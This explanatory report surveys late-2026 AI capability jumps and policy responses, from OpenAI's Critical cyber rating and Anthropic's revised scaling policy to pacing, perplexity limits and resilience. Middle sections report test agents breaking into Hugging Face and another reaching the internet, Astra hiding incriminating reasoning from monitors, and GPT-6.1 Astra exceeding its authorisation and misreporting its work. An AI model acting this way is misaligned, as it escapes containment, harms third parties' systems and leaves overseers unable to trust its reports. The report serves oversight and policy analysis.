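The index gives a different result when it is built only from cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that this version "unambiguously suggests" a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 obscured Mythos's lead because both models scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks then in use, but the lead became visible on newer, harder benchmarks.

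An average over many abilities can stay near its trend while one of them jumps ahead, so Marcus and Epoch AI may both be right. The cyber index is more relevant to safety policies, because they set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. A jump that is tiny compared with the *Great Eastern* can still be too large for a safety policy. If a model falls just short of a threshold, the next one, six months later, could combine six months of ordinary progress with a five-month jump. That would be eleven months of progress, almost twice what a six-month buffer allows for.

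### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

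OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that were not yet known. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

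The framework's first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published account describes only a few. The rating therefore required judgement, and OpenAI chose the stricter rating.

The August announcement was a precautionary rating, which a developer gives because its tests can't rule out danger. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Such ratings become more important as tests saturate, because a policy that required proof of danger would then stop working. The added safeguards inconvenience ordinary users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, for misuse and stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful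 cyber tools* (2026).

Up to this point, the framework mostly worked as intended. OpenAI tested the model, gave it a rating, restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and strengthened its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

But OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for Critical models when it already had a model that might need them. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and says that OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as work to come, and said that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing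 framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether the new framework would turn these emergency measures into permanent requirements.

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident and a second one in September led to longer interruptions than the thresholds alone would have caused.

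| Reason | What OpenAI stopped | Until |
|---|---|---|
| The July incident | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks later |
| The July incident and Astra's cyber ability | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Astra's possible Critical rating, 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Each piece of work met them |
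| An agent that reached the internet, 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 1 October |

Anthropic also paused some of its work. After OpenAI's disclosure, it found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

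OpenAI's main problem in July was that its safeguards did not cover all of its internal work. It had monitored frontier training runs and the models its employees used, but not every test or training run in which a model had tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Slower progress would have left the same gap in coverage, although weaker agents might have done less damage.

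The repairs were largely improvised. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol has tools. The monitoring increases the inference compute for that work by roughly 20%. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

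An incident in September tested these arrangements, when an internal research model that should have been offline during training reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the human response took about five times as long as it should have.

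OpenAI then suspended work on its most capable models for 11 days and set AI agents to attack its own research environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found no easy way to get out without being detected by the monitors. When training resumed, OpenAI cut off internet access completely.

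That is a blunter safeguard than monitoring, but it doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour, which may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and includes less incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to, though it broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. Even if progress is steady, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning becomes less useful as the model gets better at hiding it.

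### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model involved in the September incident. In tests, Astra sometimes continued a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, or inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said that users want a model that persists with difficult tasks, but that a persistent model may also be more willing to go around an obstacle it should respect.

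GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behaviour. A capability threshold alone would not have stopped its release, because OpenAI had already released a model with a Critical rating. The framework partly allows for stopping a release over behaviour, since it lists following instructions among the safeguards that can justify a release and leaves OpenAI to decide how effective each safeguard has to be. The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to enforce such a standard at some commercial cost.

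Behaviour is harder to measure than ability, though, as the results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI built a test modelled on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Yet AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint. The two tests put the models in different situations, and Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test evidently did not carry over to AISI's.

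OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. thezvi thought it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways. The cancellation delayed a new Astra by less than seven weeks. That delay was a real sacrifice in a close race, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a problem took a year to fix.

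### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy set out a scale of AI Safety Levels and committed the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models' abilities exceeded its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also promised to define each level, with tests for early warning signs, before it reached the level below it.

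That second promise lapsed first. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had set thresholds for level 4 but had not defined the detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment.

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to a more flexible response. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

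thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions, though it deserves credit for saying so openly. A second post by thezvi calls the new version a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. What remains is mostly a duty to explain. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of future safety work, and it keeps its level 3 safeguards.

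OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's rewrite came about six weeks before Mythos Preview and five months before the Hugging Face incident, so no jump in capabilities forced it. The company justified the rewrite by citing competition, which Vinge expected to defeat strict rules at any speed of progress. Anthropic still paused some of its work in August, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it will.

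### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, in a statement quoted by thezvi. This was her interpretation of the report and the policy, and as of early November Anthropic had not yet published its own interpretation. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to ETV Bharat.

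OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, Critical, is much harder to reach. A model meets it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. A twofold speed-up could therefore count as dramatic under another company's policy while falling well short of Critical under OpenAI's. OpenAI's lower threshold requires a model as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer in 2024. In the company's own survey, nearly all the researchers already preferred their latest model to that.

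Research speed also determines how often a developer needs to test for all other dangers. At five times the 2024 pace, a developer that tests every six months would make two and a half years' worth of progress between tests. At twice the former pace, reports that were adequate every three to six months would be needed every six weeks to three months to cover the same progress, and the cyber and biological tests behind them would have to speed up as well.

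## Proposals for governing AI when a jump cannot be ruled out

Governments face the same timing problem as AI developers, but with less information about the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

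### What waiting can teach

The dilemma is mild if progress is smooth, because a year's delay then provides a year's evidence, but the year before a jump may provide very little. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns that after a sudden leap in capabilities it could even be too late to reduce the risk.

That edition mentions two arrangements that could ease the dilemma. One is to require safeguards once new evidence of danger appears, but this fails if the evidence and the danger arrive together. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. This can still work after a jump, because the model stays unreleased until someone shows it is safe. But it doesn't prevent models from causing harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

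In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should use their first rules to gather evidence. They point out that calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help officials identify and study AI risks. A duty to report does little damage if the risk turns out to be small, but it helps less against a jump, because nobody can report on a system that doesn't exist yet.

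### Amodei's case for pacing

Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. Employees of AI companies published an open letter on the subject in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Three months earlier he had asked only for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

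Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He also argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026, they could learn a great deal from existing models, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

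His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
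4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The waiting period is the most original of these. If every model has to wait 90 days before it can help build a better one, there can be at most four complete rounds of self-improvement in a year, however quickly AI does the research. A 60-day wait allows six rounds, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The limit would have a large effect in an intelligence explosion, but little effect while each round takes many months anyway.

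A waiting period would also be useful after a jump, because testers would have two or three months to study the new model before it could work on its successor. However, somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The rule also doesn't stop a company from selling the new model or using it for other work during those months, so it depends on the government's power to block those uses.

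### How much time the measures would buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the delays. In his model, he generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
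|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait voluntarily, as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). In Lifland's model, that postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The company loses little because research continues in the meantime.

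Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by these very uncertain estimates, his most concrete measure would add less than half a year. Lifland considers even two years too short. He expects that building superintelligent AI safely will first require many years of work, longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would let American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

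Amodei had rejected a pause in his essay as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The first reason counts against pausing alone, but not against a pause that includes China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Lifland. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

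If no jump or explosion was ever coming, the main drawback of pacing is that AI's benefits arrive later. People can die before a cure arrives, as Amodei's father did a few years before his disease became curable. A five-month delay to AI research could delay some cures by five months.

### Who checks, and who agrees

A promise to go slowly is of little use if outsiders can't check it. Amodei compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to the officials regulators sometimes station inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but thezvi reports that neither company gives them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also expects that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little.

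Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law, even if their reason is safety. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide for companies in this position. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

That support was missing in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. That interpretation was easy to reach because Amodei also wants tighter restrictions on advanced chip sales to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

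### A limit on how well models predict text

A pacing agreement needs a measure that every company can use. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses. The logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction error, or loss, that follows a power law as models grow. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, which the models have not seen. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

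| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the range of the last row but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a definite safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

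Limiting the smoothly changing quantity that underlies an ability is a sensible response to emergent abilities, because developers can do it even when they can't predict at what point the ability will appear. Companies would not have to name the danger in advance, but they would have to choose the limit without knowing what abilities might emerge beyond it.

Perplexity can also miss important progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later. Reasoning models appeared in those years and progress sped up, so a limit on perplexity would have missed the change, much as limits on training compute did. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from longer reasoning.

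He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible value, which makes it hard to tell how large a step is. If the lowest possible value were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 17%.

Comparing different companies' models is hard too, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. Microsoft avoided this by using OpenAI's test data and tokens, and reported 0.819 for its base model. Other companies would need a shared test. But thezvi argues that even one company's figures are useful, since they show how quickly its models are improving.

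### Settling some questions beforehand

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the institute Forethought, assume that an intelligence explosion may well happen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, which would raise many hard problems in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, a small group using AI to seize power, claims to resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds.

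Their argument does not require a jump. Fast but smooth progress would be enough to overwhelm people and institutions, because they would still deliberate at their usual speed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb. If technology had been advancing ten times as fast, 250 years' worth of progress at the actual pace would have happened before the treaty took effect.

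Advanced AI could help answer many of these questions, so it is reasonable to leave some of them for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a question needs attention now if it will become urgent before AI advisers are good enough to help, if preparing an answer takes many years, or if agreement will be harder once people know who has won.

Control over the most capable models is urgent by the first of these tests, because whoever gains it might also control the advisers. Rules for resources in space are urgent by the last test. Countries agreed to the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids national claims to the Moon, in 1967, two years before anyone landed there. It would probably have been harder to negotiate after one country had landed. By contrast, questions about how to use a particular new medicine can wait.

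Governments can prepare without knowing when an explosion will come, but they need a list of plausible problems. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend deciding in advance which events would force a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. METR's tasks are cleaner than real projects, but the best models had already reached about a working week on them by November 2026, so planners who adopted this trigger should expect to use it soon.

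If a jump came, plans and agreements made beforehand would be among the few things ready on the first day, though they wouldn't cover problems that nobody had foreseen. Early agreements can also be wrong. A law on the rights of digital minds, for instance, could grant too much or too little if legislators wrote it before anyone understood such minds. Preparation therefore still faces the evidence dilemma, but governments can limit the harm from mistakes by setting expiry dates and by agreeing first on who will decide and how, leaving the details for later. If no jump came, they would have lost mostly the time of officials and researchers.

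### Resilience without a forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that both of these approaches rest on a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful applications. Methods can improve quickly, but applications take longer to spread because firms have to reorganise their work, laws have to change, and people are rightly slow to trust a new system where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace.

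They therefore prefer policies that would help regardless of what AI turns out to do. These include protecting whistleblowers, collecting accident reports, strengthening cyber defences and improving the institutions that respond to emergencies. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, since a failure at one of them would then affect everyone.

Building resilience requires less information than the other proposals. A hospital that can run on paper records for three days is better prepared for a flood or a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an AI system. The money spent on this preparation isn't wasted if AI progress stalls. But the same hospital would be in trouble if an attack lasted three months, so planning still requires an assumption about the size of the shock.

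Early evidence on the spread of AI is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that asking a chatbot an occasional question is very different from rebuilding a business around AI.

A harder objection is that the most dangerous uses don't have to spread. One group of attackers with one capable model could do great damage before most firms adopt AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses first. That works for a large software company, but a small water utility that takes ten years to adopt AI will also take years to adopt the defences that AI makes possible. Slow diffusion can therefore leave defenders behind attackers.

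Resilience is still worth having alongside the other proposals. Bengio and colleagues, including Kapoor, expect that some incidents will happen despite safeguards and that societies will need to absorb the damage. Makrehchi would manage most uses of AI with ordinary tools such as audits and liability, and reserve capability thresholds, staged releases and emergency shutdowns for extreme cases.

| | Pacing | Advance preparation | Resilience |
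|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about progress | It passes through steps that somebody can measure and limit | It may be too fast for institutions, with or without a jump | Its effects spread slowly, even if methods improve quickly |
| Information needed | Reliable data from inside companies | A list of likely problems | Knowledge of society's weak points |
| If a jump comes | The new model may have to wait before building its successor | Plans exist for the problems on the list | Damage is smaller, up to the size of shock that the defences can absorb |
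| Cost if none comes | Later benefits, and a lead at risk if rivals don't slow down | Officials' time, and some premature rules | Low, because most measures are useful anyway |

### When to act before the evidence is in

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a government's choice between paying for safeguards now and waiting for a warning depends on whether progress jumps and whether the warning comes in time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a dangerous ability will appear within five years. It would do 100 units of harm without safeguards and 20 with them, and the safeguards cost 10. If the government waits, it has a 90% chance of getting a warning in time if progress is smooth, but only a 10% chance if the ability comes in a jump.

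1. Acting now costs 10 for the safeguards plus 40% of 20, a total of 18.
2. Waiting under smooth progress costs 40% of (90% × 30 + 10% × 100), or 14.8. The 30 is the cost of safeguards plus the remaining harm.
3. Waiting when the ability comes in a jump costs 40% of (10% × 30 + 90% × 100), or 37.2.

Waiting is slightly better than acting now if progress is certain to be smooth, and much worse if there is a jump. The two choices are equally good when the probability that the ability comes in a jump, if it comes at all, is about 14%. Above that probability, the government should act now.

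The result is even more sensitive to the quality of warning under smooth progress.

| Chance of timely warning if progress is smooth | Act now if the probability of a jump exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 70% | Act now in any case |

With a 70% chance of warning, the government should act even if it is sure there will be no jump. Fast progress, weak tests or secretive companies could reduce the chance of warning to that level. People who disagree about jumps may therefore still agree on early action if they agree that the warning system is poor.

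The cost of the safeguards matters too. If they cost 5 instead of 10, acting now is as good as waiting, even when progress is certain to be smooth and warnings come 90% of the time. This favours starting with cheap measures such as incident reporting and better cyber defences.

The obsolescence claim, however, weakens the case for early action. Suppose that safeguards built for today's systems work badly after a jump and leave 60 units of harm instead of 20. The probability of a jump would then have to exceed 50%, rather than 14%, for acting now to be the better choice. Someone who believes that a jump will make every existing safeguard useless has little reason to build more, and should instead try to prevent the jump or prepare to recover from it. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which make waiting less attractive, and the chance that a government could learn to design cheaper safeguards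 while it waits, which makes waiting more attractive.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The nearest thing to an American national policy on pacing was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It sets no limit on speed, and nobody can enforce it in court. In a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that discussions under the accord could take up the company's proposal on perplexity.

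Congress had passed no mandatory rules for frontier models, and politicians were still arguing about whether a federal law should override state laws. thezvi quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further and companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. None of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a company to slow down.

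The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. The channel could reduce the danger that one country mistakes an accident for an attack. It does much less than an agreement to limit development, which would require each country to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

Governments had moved further on resilience. By late November, the United States had a national policy on nucleic acid screening, according to thezvi. This means checking orders for synthetic DNA and RNA so that suppliers don't unknowingly send someone the ingredients of a dangerous virus. In early December, the federal government and eight large technology companies also urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, thezvi reported. Both measures would be useful even without further progress in AI, which probably made them easier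 to adopt than a limit on the industry's speed.
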